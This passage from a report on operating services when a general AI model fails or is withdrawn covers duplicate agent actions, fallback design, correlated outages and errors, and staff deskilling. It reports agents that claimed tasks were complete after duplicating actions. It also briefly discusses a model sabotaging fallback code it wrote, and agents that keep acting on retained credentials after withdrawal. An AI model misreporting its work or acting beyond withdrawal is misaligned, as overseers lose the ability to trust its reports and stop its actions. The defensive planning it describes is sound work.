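A compensating action, such as sending a correction, doesn't always undo the harm. A correction won't help a resident who has already cancelled hospital transport to wait at home for water. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

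*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool response so that a fresh agent can take over unfinished work. If general reasoning has been withdrawn, there may be no fresh agent, so a dispatcher must be able to understand the log quickly. Urgent matters, such as an unanswered crew request or a dialysis patient, should appear at the top, before the pages of model output.

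The crew booking is the hardest step to recover. If an agent checks the rota, finds no booking and books again, it can book the crew twice, because the first request may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this kind of recovery in 25,930 runs with simulated ticket, email, billing and other services. When an action had gone through but the confirmation was lost, leading models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. Both requests then took effect. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

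Li proved that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Until a delayed request arrives, it looks the same as a lost one. Anyone who would book again after a lost request would therefore also book again after a delayed one, and two crews would turn up. The same is true of a dispatcher who checks the rota before phoning.

Waiting isn't a good substitute for keys. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, a rule of waiting up to an hour before checking got every action done exactly once in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted keys and the software attached them automatically, the success rate was 94% and the average run took a minute and a half. Just offering agents keys on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, because they nearly always used them. A utility buying a new rota system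 should ask whether it accepts keys.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions but don't show whether an action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent's actions at various points and then replayed them. A system with logs, keys and a check of the receiving system's records repeated none of 200 actions, while simpler systems repeated 117. Removing the check caused no duplicates, but the software then couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect in any of the 100 cases where a crash followed it. Xu tested one system on one computer at a time, with a simulated receiving service.

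The full protection cut the number of actions the system could process to about a seventh, which hardly matters to a utility that sends ten requests a minute. Log failure is a more relevant drawback. When Xu made log writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

Withdrawing the model also leaves the agent's credentials in place. The orchestrator may still hold a password for the rota and a queue of actions that the model approved before going offline. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restart can revive permission that an agent has already used, so an agent approved to hire one contractor might hire a second. Xu's full system checked permission immediately before each action and blocked all 100 actions whose permission was invalid or out of date, while the simplest system carried out all 100. Staff who withdraw a model they distrust should therefore cancel the agent's access in each business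 system, as well as its access to the model.

### Amazon's case against fallback

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that fallbacks often do more harm than good. Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson wrote the article based on a 2006 internal document called "Modes Considered Harmful", according to a blog post with the same title as the article (2019).

Gabrielson's main example dates from around 2001, when Amazon's website began showing how fast each product could ship. Each web server stored recent results locally in a cache to avoid querying the main database every time. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped too,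 worldwide.

The fallback had turned a missing detail on a web page into a global outage. Gabrielson argues that this kind of failure is hard to prevent because engineers can't easily reproduce the conditions that trigger a fallback. Bugs can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. He also asks why the company doesn't use the fallback all the time if it is good enough to rely on in a crisis.

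This is a strong argument against replacing a lost function with an improvised one, but a weaker argument against shedding the function. In 2001, Amazon could have left the shipping speeds off the page. AWS recommends something similar in *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, where a service that can't reach its database queues customers' changes and saves them later.

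Gabrielson prefers several alternatives to fallback, and some suit a model that someone may withdraw on purpose better than others. Making the main system more reliable doesn't help, since a court can forbid a model that has never failed. Letting the caller handle the error works for a program that can try again in an hour, but not for a resident who smells petrol.

Sending data out before anyone needs it is more useful. The utility can load valve maps onto the crews' tablets every night, so that they still have the maps if they lose the agent at noon. But one of Gabrielson's examples would be a liability when staff withdraw an agent deliberately. Amazon sends its servers login credentials in advance that stay valid for many hours, in case the system that issues them fails. An agent with credentials like these could keep acting for hours after staff decided to stop it, unless the business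 systems also checked a list of cancelled credentials.

The alternative best suited to withdrawal is to keep the fallback running alongside the main system, so that it is constantly tested. The water utility could let the PLCs run the pumps one day a week. If that adds $30 in electricity each time, it would cost about $1,560 a year. The utility could also send a random tenth of repair reports to the dispatcher instead of the model. If the dispatcher's orders turn out just as well, the utility should seriously consider Gabrielson's question of whether it needs the model for that job.

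A partial trial wouldn't have caught the problem in 2001, though. One web server without its cache would have put little load on the database, and the trouble began only when all the servers lost their caches together. Similarly, a dispatcher who easily handles a tenth of the repair reports may not cope with all of them on a day when billing questions and contamination reports also go to people. AWS's agent guidance recommends injecting failures every quarter in a test environment, but those tests have the same weakness unless they include realistic load. If a service can't do without a fallback, Gabrielson advises using it in the real system as often as possible. That is another reason for the utility to switch the model off for every job at once, at a time when staff can turn it back on.

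## When the fallback fails together with the model

A fallback that works in regular use may still fail when the utility loses its model, because the same event can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Two components are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other has failed. The operator can multiply their failure rates to find out how often both will be down, but only if the components are independent.

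### The beta factor

Suppose the water utility can use two model providers, each of which is down 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the year, or about 13 minutes.

The beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, allows for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from events that disable both, and that the rest are independent. If each component is down for a fraction q of the time, both are down for about

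βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With β at 10%, the first term is 4.4 hours a year and the second is 11 minutes. The utility would be without both providers for about four and a half hours a year, about 20 times longer than if the providers failed independently.

A third provider would nearly eliminate the 11 minutes but leave the 4.4 hours, because in this model a shared cause disables every provider at once. Reducing β to 5% would remove more than two hours. The utility therefore gains more from making its backup different than from adding another similar one.

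The 0.5% is realistic. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that in early September 2026 Anthropic listed 99.5% availability for its API over 90 days, and OpenAI listed 99.94% for its own. The 10% is only an illustration. The scoring method in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives hardware a β between 0.5% and 10%, depending on how well engineers have separated the parts. General models have no such standard figures. Their β also depends on why the model is withdrawn, and it is 100% if an order bans all language models from water control.

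### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026. The times below are Pacific, and most come from WIRED's reporting.

| Service | Start | End | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
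| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., with more errors before OpenAI closed the incident at 9:55 | A "routing error" |

All three services had trouble for at least 34 minutes. None of the companies described a total outage. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status updates, which show that by 8:25 only two Claude models still had unusually many errors. OpenAI told WIRED that some users couldn't reach ChatGPT or Codex. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google hadn't acknowledged an incident and its cloud status history showed none.

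SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners". It didn't name the partners or explain what had failed in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Elon Musk said the company was taking steps to prevent a repeat.

Neither company has said whether Anthropic was among the affected partners, and Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED. But Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Claude's trouble also began within minutes of Grok's, so the Memphis failure may have caused at least part of it, although Anthropic uses other companies' data centres too. If Memphis was the cause, a utility that kept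 Grok as its backup for Claude would have lost both to a fault at one site, even though competing companies make the two models.

OpenAI's outage looks separate, since it started more than an hour later and the company gave its own cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported the next day that public information hadn't confirmed a common cause for all three outages. Much of the coverage blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's incident history.

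Overlaps like this one can easily happen by chance. Wu's registry covers 22 months, or about 16,000 hours. If the Anthropic and OpenAI disruptions in it had started at random times, their numbers and average lengths in hours would give an expected number of overlapping pairs of

303 × 175 × (2.8 + 5.1) / 16,000 ≈ 26,

or more than one a month. Many of these disruptions affected only some products, so a customer would have lost both providers less often. It is rarer for all three companies to have trouble together, as Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, pointed out that morning.

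ITPro reported another theory from some users, that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed routing, not a surge, but automatic failover makes this kind of overload a real risk. Suppose two providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and half of its traffic moves to the other, the second faces a load of 105% of its capacity.

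OpenAI had a similar failure on 19 July 2026, when it lost one regional copy of a database that an internal identity service needed, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. The remaining capacity couldn't carry the full load, and automatic failover didn't redirect enough traffic. A backup that works for one customer can fail when thousands of customers switch to it at once.

### Both down or both wrong

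Two models can share infrastructure, errors, or both. Staff will quickly notice if a single fault in shared infrastructure leaves the utility with no answers, but they may never notice if both models give the same wrong answer.

A backup that runs the same model on different servers can survive an outage but will make the same kinds of mistakes. Salesforce's gateway, for example, switches from OpenAI's servers to the same model on Microsoft's when OpenAI has an outage.

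Errors that the backup model shares with the first are a serious problem if the utility has withdrawn the first model for giving wrong answers, or if it uses the backup to check the first model's answers. They matter little in an ordinary outage, because the utility already tolerates similar mistakes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to avoid shared software errors by having several people write the same program separately. A system would run all the versions and follow the majority. The method would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently.

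In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases.

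The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. For example, more than one student independently made the mistake of comparing two angles by their cosines. This method is correct in exact arithmetic, but very small angles have almost identical cosines, so a computer with limited precision can treat different angles as equal.

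The experiment showed that separate versions help, although people sometimes cite it as proof that they are useless. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case about 2% of the time. That is far more than the roughly 0.05% expected if failures were independent, but the second program was still usually right. A majority vote among three programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program. The benefit of adding a second program was much smaller than an engineer would expect from multiplying the failure rates.

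### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies are less independent than the students were, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task matching résumés to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked wrong answers at random on four-choice questions, they would agree 33% of the time.

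Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across different providers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and also that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

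This makes it harder to choose a backup, since the two best models may also be the two that share the most errors. The models in both papers are more than a year old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be independent.

The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor. An operator who wants one model to check another needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is. Suppose the town's model and the model that checks it each miss 2% of contamination reports. Both would miss the same report one time in 2,500 if their errors were independent, but one time in 100 if the second model missed half of the reports that the first one missed.

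The utility can measure this by collecting reports that the first model missed and sending them to the second. With only 20 contamination reports a year, it would have too few misses to learn much. It could use realistic test messages instead, but someone other than the two models should write them, because a model may leave out the kind of message that it would fail to recognise.

A second provider therefore protects less well against wrong answers than against outages and model retirements, which are the strongest case for a multi-model policy like the Pentagon's. A keyword list chosen by staff may catch fewer contamination reports overall than a second model, but it may catch more of those the first model misses. The utility should compare possible backups on those misses as well as on overall accuracy.

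### Fallback code that the model wrote

A utility may ask its general model to write or update the PLC's program, since coding is one of general models' strengths. The finished program runs without the model, so a model outage causes no problem. If the model is retired, the program keeps running, but the utility needs someone else who can maintain it. A suspected fault in the model is a bigger problem, because the fallback may contain the same mistake that made the staff withdraw the model.

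Suppose the neighbouring utility's level sensor reports 500 cm, a full tank, when its cable breaks, but the model that wrote the PLC program assumes a broken sensor reports zero. If the model also wrote the tests, they probably simulate a broken cable with a reading of zero, and the program passes. When the cable does break, the tank seems full to both the model and the PLC program, so the pumps stay off even after the utility switches from one to the other.

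The fallback could share several kinds of flaw with the model:

- a wrong belief about the equipment, such as what a broken sensor reports
- a gap in the instructions that the model filled in the same way both times
- a weakness in a software library that the model used in both the gate and the PLC program
- sabotage, if someone tampered with the model before it wrote the code

Sabotage is the hardest of these to find by reading the code. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how to alter a compiler, the program that translates source code into code a computer can run. The altered compiler adds a secret way in whenever it compiles a login program, and it copies its hidden behavior into new versions of itself. The source code of both programs looks clean. If a general model writes the PLC's code and also controls the tools that build and install it, checking the source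 isn't enough to rule out sabotage.

Having people write the fallback doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the students' programs shared flaws. The best protection is to keep the fallback small. If the PLC's rule depends only on a level from 0 to 500 in whole centimetres and on whether the pump is running, there are 501 × 2 = 1,002 possible inputs, and a test can try them all. Someone who knows the tank should write down the correct result for each range of levels without looking at the model's tests. They might also know what the sensor reports when its cable breaks.

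### What a machine-checked proof covers

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test this way. Engineers can instead prove mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input, and use a separate program called a proof checker to confirm each step. The checker rejects any invalid proof, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Formal verification used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. This makes proof a realistic option for a fallback controller that only a few engineers maintain.

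A proof covers only the property that someone stated. In one of Anthropic's examples, a proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a common and dangerous kind of bug, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library calculates the right answer. A PLC program could have the same kind of proof and still start the pump when the tank is full.

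The utility could ask for a more useful property, such as "whenever the reading is below 137.5 cm, the program turns the pumps on within one second". The model might write a correct program and a valid proof, and the tank could still run dry when the cable breaks, because the reading would be 500. The program should also be required to call an operator when the reading jumps to the end of its range, but the proof checker can't detect that this requirement is missing.

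Proof therefore guards against mistakes in the code but not in the stated property. If the model also writes the property, the same error about the sensor can appear in both. But a property may be one line long when the program has hundreds, so a person has much less to check. An operator or an electrician should be able to read it in plain words and ask what happens when each sensor, valve or pump fails.

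The proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, and it applies to only one version of the program. If the model changes the PLC's code in March, the proof from January doesn't cover the new version. The utility should install an update only after the checker has accepted a proof for it, and should run the checker on a computer the model can't alter.

### Checking whether a backup is independent

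Two disruptions at OpenAI show how many dependencies a model and its backup can share without appearing related. On 23 July 2026, a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure accidentally removed network routes during maintenance, according to OpenAI (2026). Engineers restored the connections, but the supplier's automatic defence against attacks then dropped traffic in more regions and caused a second wave of errors. OpenAI also reported that a configuration update two days later stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, which disrupted logins to ChatGPT, the API and Codex. A customer who kept one of these products as the backup for another could have lost both each time.

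The utility can compare its possible backups by asking what each one shares with the model.

| What they might share | A second provider's model | The PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Both models may run in the same data centre | A local power cut stops the PLC and the pumps, but not a distant model |
| Network | Both need the utility's internet connection | It needs no outside connection to read the level and switch the pump |
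| Identity | One login service may hold the keys to both | Staff may need that login service to change its settings |
| Data | Both read the same messages and tank levels | It may use the same level sensor as the model |
| Supplier | Both companies may rent from the same cloud provider | One contractor may maintain both the PLC and the model's software |
| Authorship | Developers trained both on much of the same text | The model may have written its latest update |
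| People | One engineer may be the only person who can fix either | The same engineer may be the only one who knows its program |

Some shared dependencies don't matter. If the power fails at the pump house, a PLC with its own battery still can't pump water, so the utility needs a generator for the pumps first. A shared level sensor matters much more, because one false reading can cause errors in the model, the gate and the PLC at the same time. The mechanical float switch, which works without that sensor, would fix this cheaply.

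The utility can test some rows itself. It can unplug the internet connection, turn off the login service, or disconnect the main level sensor while someone watches the tank, and see which backups keep working. Power and suppliers are harder to check because they depend on equipment inside other companies' buildings. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks. Nobody has publicly linked the cracks to the September outage, but a customer comparing Claude with Grok would have had little reason to ask about the turbines.

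Even a correct answer about whether two models share a data centre can soon go out of date. SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), says that either side can end Anthropic's computing agreements on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that Anthropic's amended filing gives January 2027 as the earliest date for notice on the first agreement, so its models could leave that capacity by early April. Such moves could separate two models by summer that share a data centre this winter, or later bring separate models into the same building.

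The utility should therefore ask both providers where their models run, use its contracts to require notice of major changes, and ask again at each renewal. If a small customer gets no answer, it should assume that both models can fail together and make sure that the PLCs and staff can keep essential functions going without either model.

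## People as the fallback

Many plans for losing a general model end with staff taking over. At the water utility, a dispatcher writes the repair orders and someone answers the phone. This works only if the utility has enough people who can still do the work, can find out what is going on, and have the authority and tools to act. The operator should check each of these conditions separately.

### Five people and 2,000 contacts

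Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 2,000 customer contacts a day, each of which would take a person six minutes. The bank still employs five people in customer service, with seven working hours each. In a day they can handle

5 × 7 × 60 / 6 = 350 contacts,

or 17.5% of the total. Answering everyone would take 29 people.

Many of the other 1,650 customers will try again. If half do so the next day, the bank will get 2,825 contacts on day two, and the daily total will climb towards 3,650. A recorded message asking people with routine questions to wait a week would help. If it cut the share who try again to a quarter, the total would level off at 2,550.

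The bank has to decide in advance which kinds of contact matter most, because staff who sort contacts on the day have less time to answer them. If staff spent half a minute on each of the 2,000 contacts to see what it was about, they would use almost 17 of their 35 hours. A phone menu with an option for stolen cards sorts calls without staff or a model, but someone has to choose the options beforehand.

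Even 17.5% is probably optimistic, since urgent contacts tend to take longer than average. The bank's records might show this:

| Reason for contact | Contacts a day | Minutes each | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card | 80 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Suspected fraud | 70 | 15 | 17.5 |
| No access to money | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 210 | | 34.2 |

These 210 contacts, about a tenth of the total, would fill the day. If the bank considers anything else urgent, it needs more people. It could keep a list of employees in other departments who have done the job within the past year.

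The people on that list may be busy when the bank needs them. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, writes that AI tools now find security flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. Bank of America reportedly hired 1,000 contractors for this work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. If a faulty fix took down the bank's agent, the IT staff who could set up the manual systems would be busy repairing the fault.

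### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied operators of industrial plants, made the classic argument about skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She points out that designers who see people as unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. But skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator can end up performing like an inexperienced one.

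Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so their training may need the most spending.

At the water utility, a dispatcher who used to write 40 repair orders a day might now write only the two that the model can't handle. When the model goes offline, the dispatcher has to write all 40 again, which someone hired after the utility adopted the model has never done.

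Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier studies to support its argument and does not measure how quickly people lose skills. In *Ironies of Automation*, a later review named after the paper, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that later caused accidents, and considers those problems still unresolved.

### Doctors with and without AI

Some of the best evidence on how AI affects unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

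Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

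The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' rate before they had the tool.

The study has several weaknesses, many of which Budzyń and colleagues list. Patients before and after differed, and statistical adjustment may not have corrected for this. Centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after a few good months. Poland had also suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking, which could have helped settle this. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial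 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it isn't clear whether patients were chosen at random for examinations without AI, and questions how well the result applies to American doctors, whose target rate is 35%.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using an AI tool for colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't need laboratory results.

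| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the tool. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the tool was removed, and the inexperienced group was gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

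The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, which resembles an outage. The Norwegian doctors had lost the tool for good, as happens when a system is retired. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after the AI is removed. Their averages cover months of work, so they could hide a dip in the first few days.

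Other studies also point away from lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese study in which detection rates without AI held steady after the tool was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors' work and concluded that training with AI had improved trainees' later colonoscopies. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", the review's term for a finding from a single study or a weak design. The review doesn't discuss the Norwegian trial, which came out in June, shortly before Sánchez searched the literature.

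If the Polish drop was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Attention may return faster than skill, which would fit the Norwegian result. But if lost attention is the cause, regular practice wouldn't be enough to keep people ready.

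All these tools were narrow image detectors, and the doctors still did every examination themselves. A general model can take over a whole job, so a dispatcher may go a year without writing a repair order. The loss of skill could then be much greater, but the colonoscopy studies can't show how much.

### Working out what is going on

A skilled person still needs to know the current state of the system. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time (the crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes) and must act on very little information.

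The operator should count the time a person needs to understand the situation as part of the switch. If an employee at the neighbouring utility needs half an hour for this before starting the pumps by hand, the tank needs the same large reserve as it would if someone had to approve each switch to the PLC.

Asking staff to watch the model all day doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pipe at the neighbouring utility starts leaking 150 m³ an hour, and the model runs the pumps longer, so staff see the tank at its usual level. If the model then goes offline, they take over pumps with only 50 m³ an hour to spare at peak demand instead of 200, and they don't know why.

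For this reason, Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully. A service can do both if each step down triggers an alarm that staff can't miss. The utility should also monitor how much the model is doing to keep things normal, for example by recording the pumps' daily running hours. An ordinary program could print those hours each morning, along with the tank levels and unfinished repairs, so that whoever takes over has a recent record to read.

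### Permission and passwords

Staff may know what to do but lack the tools or authority to do it. The utility may have cut its dispatch software licences from 12 to two when the agent took over repair orders. A dispatcher may need a manager's signature to book crew overtime that the agent had permission to book. If only the head of water quality can issue a "do not drink" notice, nobody can warn the town while that person is on a flight.

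The quickest check is to have the most junior person on the night shift try each essential task from start to finish, using their own login. Every time they have to phone someone, the utility has found a permission to change or a second contact to name.

Bainbridge mentions a plant with the opposite problem, where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them. Those operators had the authority to take over and plenty of practice.

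### Paper and radios in November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 showed how organisations cope when important software fails. None involved withdrawing an AI model from a service, so they are only indirect evidence.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November and stopped departures nationwide as a precaution, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) later reported that incompatible routers had flooded the agency's network with messages. Airways Magazine's *Explained* notes that this network carries both voice and flight data. A controller who loses the flight data may therefore also lose the voice line needed to ask a colleague for it.

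The FAA lifted the stop after more than four hours, but airlines took days to recover. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, reports that airlines cancelled 9,201 flights on Friday, 6,698 on Saturday and at least 1,956 by Sunday evening. Almost half of the cancellations came after the day of the failure. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities, and airlines used radios, spreadsheets and phone calls for much of the work of matching them up again. Javier Vidal, who runs the airport software company Moonware, told Lin that ground crews "don't know what operations have already happened to the plane". They knew how to refuel or clean an aircraft but couldn't tell which ones needed it.

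Vidal sells software to replace these methods and so has an interest in blaming them. The aircraft would have been in the wrong places whatever tools the crews used, and there is no comparison with an airline that had better tools. Still, manual work did get the airlines moving again, and most of the cancellations were over by the third day.

A Microsoft outage disrupted courts, hospitals and police departments. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that it interrupted Outlook email and Teams meetings as well as the AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI agents weren't the cause. An office that planned to coordinate by email if it lost Copilot would have lost both. A printed list of phone numbers would solve this problem, as long as the office's phones don't run through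 Teams.

The bank failures provide less evidence about manual working. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments. Neither Walker nor Grantham-Philips and colleagues give figures for how much work bank staff or Microsoft's customers managed by hand. Such figures would be more useful to an operator than another account of the cause, because they would show what share of normal service people can provide.

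David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations are cutting cross-checks, tests and safeguards to run faster and cheaper. Organisations can cut spare staff for the same reason, since these staff seem to contribute nothing on a normal day.

### An emergency manual

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends writing an emergency manual for each critical process that depends on an agent, starting with those whose loss would do the most damage. The manual should cover:

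- the conditions for switching to manual work
- each step, for a reader who isn't an expert
- the logins that staff will need
- whom to call, and who stands in for them
- how long each task should take
- the conditions for returning to the agent

According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous mistake is storing the manual in a system that depends on the agent. AWS recommends keeping offline copies and warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out.

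AWS suggests fixed triggers to prevent arguments when the decision has to be made, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes or a complete outage of five minutes. These would detect an outage, but for other kinds of withdrawal, the manual should name the person who can order the switch without a trigger.

AWS recommends that staff talk through the manual procedures every quarter in a tabletop exercise, and carry them out in full twice a year in a copy of the system that real customers don't use. The advice is sensible, but AWS gives no results to show how much it helps.

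### A day without the model

A practice copy of the system has no angry customers and nobody off sick. To find out whether people can run the real service, the water utility has to withdraw the model from it for a while. It could run the exercise like this:

1. A month ahead, choose a quiet weekday, write down the minimum service level for each essential function, and name one person who can stop the exercise.
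2. The day before, check that the model can be back within ten minutes and turn off any automatic failover to another model.
3. At 9 a.m., block the agent's access to the pumps, messages and repair orders. Give staff no help beyond the printed manual.
4. During the day, send in invented reports of leaks and contamination. Mark them in a list that only the observers can see, so that they can stop a crew from digging up a road for nothing.
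5. Every half hour, record the tank levels, the unfinished urgent work and anything staff couldn't do.
6. End the exercise early if a tank nears its limit or a real emergency starts.
7. At 5 p.m., enter the handwritten records into the system, then give the model its jobs back one at a time.
8. Within a week, review the results and give each repair an owner and a date.

Four measurements show how well the fallback worked, and each suggests where to look if it didn't.

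| Measurement | How to take it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time to minimum service | Minutes from blocking the agent until every essential function meets its minimum | Staff couldn't log in, find the manual or see what was happening |
| Errors | Share of real and invented cases that staff got wrong | Staff have lost skills, or the manual is out of date |
| Backlog | Urgent work still waiting at each half-hour check | The utility has too few people |
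| Time to return | Hours from the decision to restore the model until it has all its jobs and the records agree | The paper records don't match the system |

The utility should not conclude too much from a one-day exercise. If staff catch all 20 invented contamination reports, the 3 / n rule shows only that they probably miss fewer than 15% of similar ones. A backlog that grows by five repair orders a day looks harmless after one day but would reach 100 after 20 working days. People will also skip lunch to get through an exercise but can't do that for a month, so recording overtime and missed breaks gives a better idea of how long they could keep going.

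The first exercise can be smaller, perhaps an hour of handling only repair orders without the model. Later exercises should cover every job at once, then a night or weekend, and eventually a day that staff aren't told about in advance. Otherwise the utility learns only how well its best people perform when they know an exercise is coming.

### Is it worth practising on real customers?

A live exercise costs money, annoys customers and could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Exercises pay for themselves when

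n × (c + r × h) < p × s,

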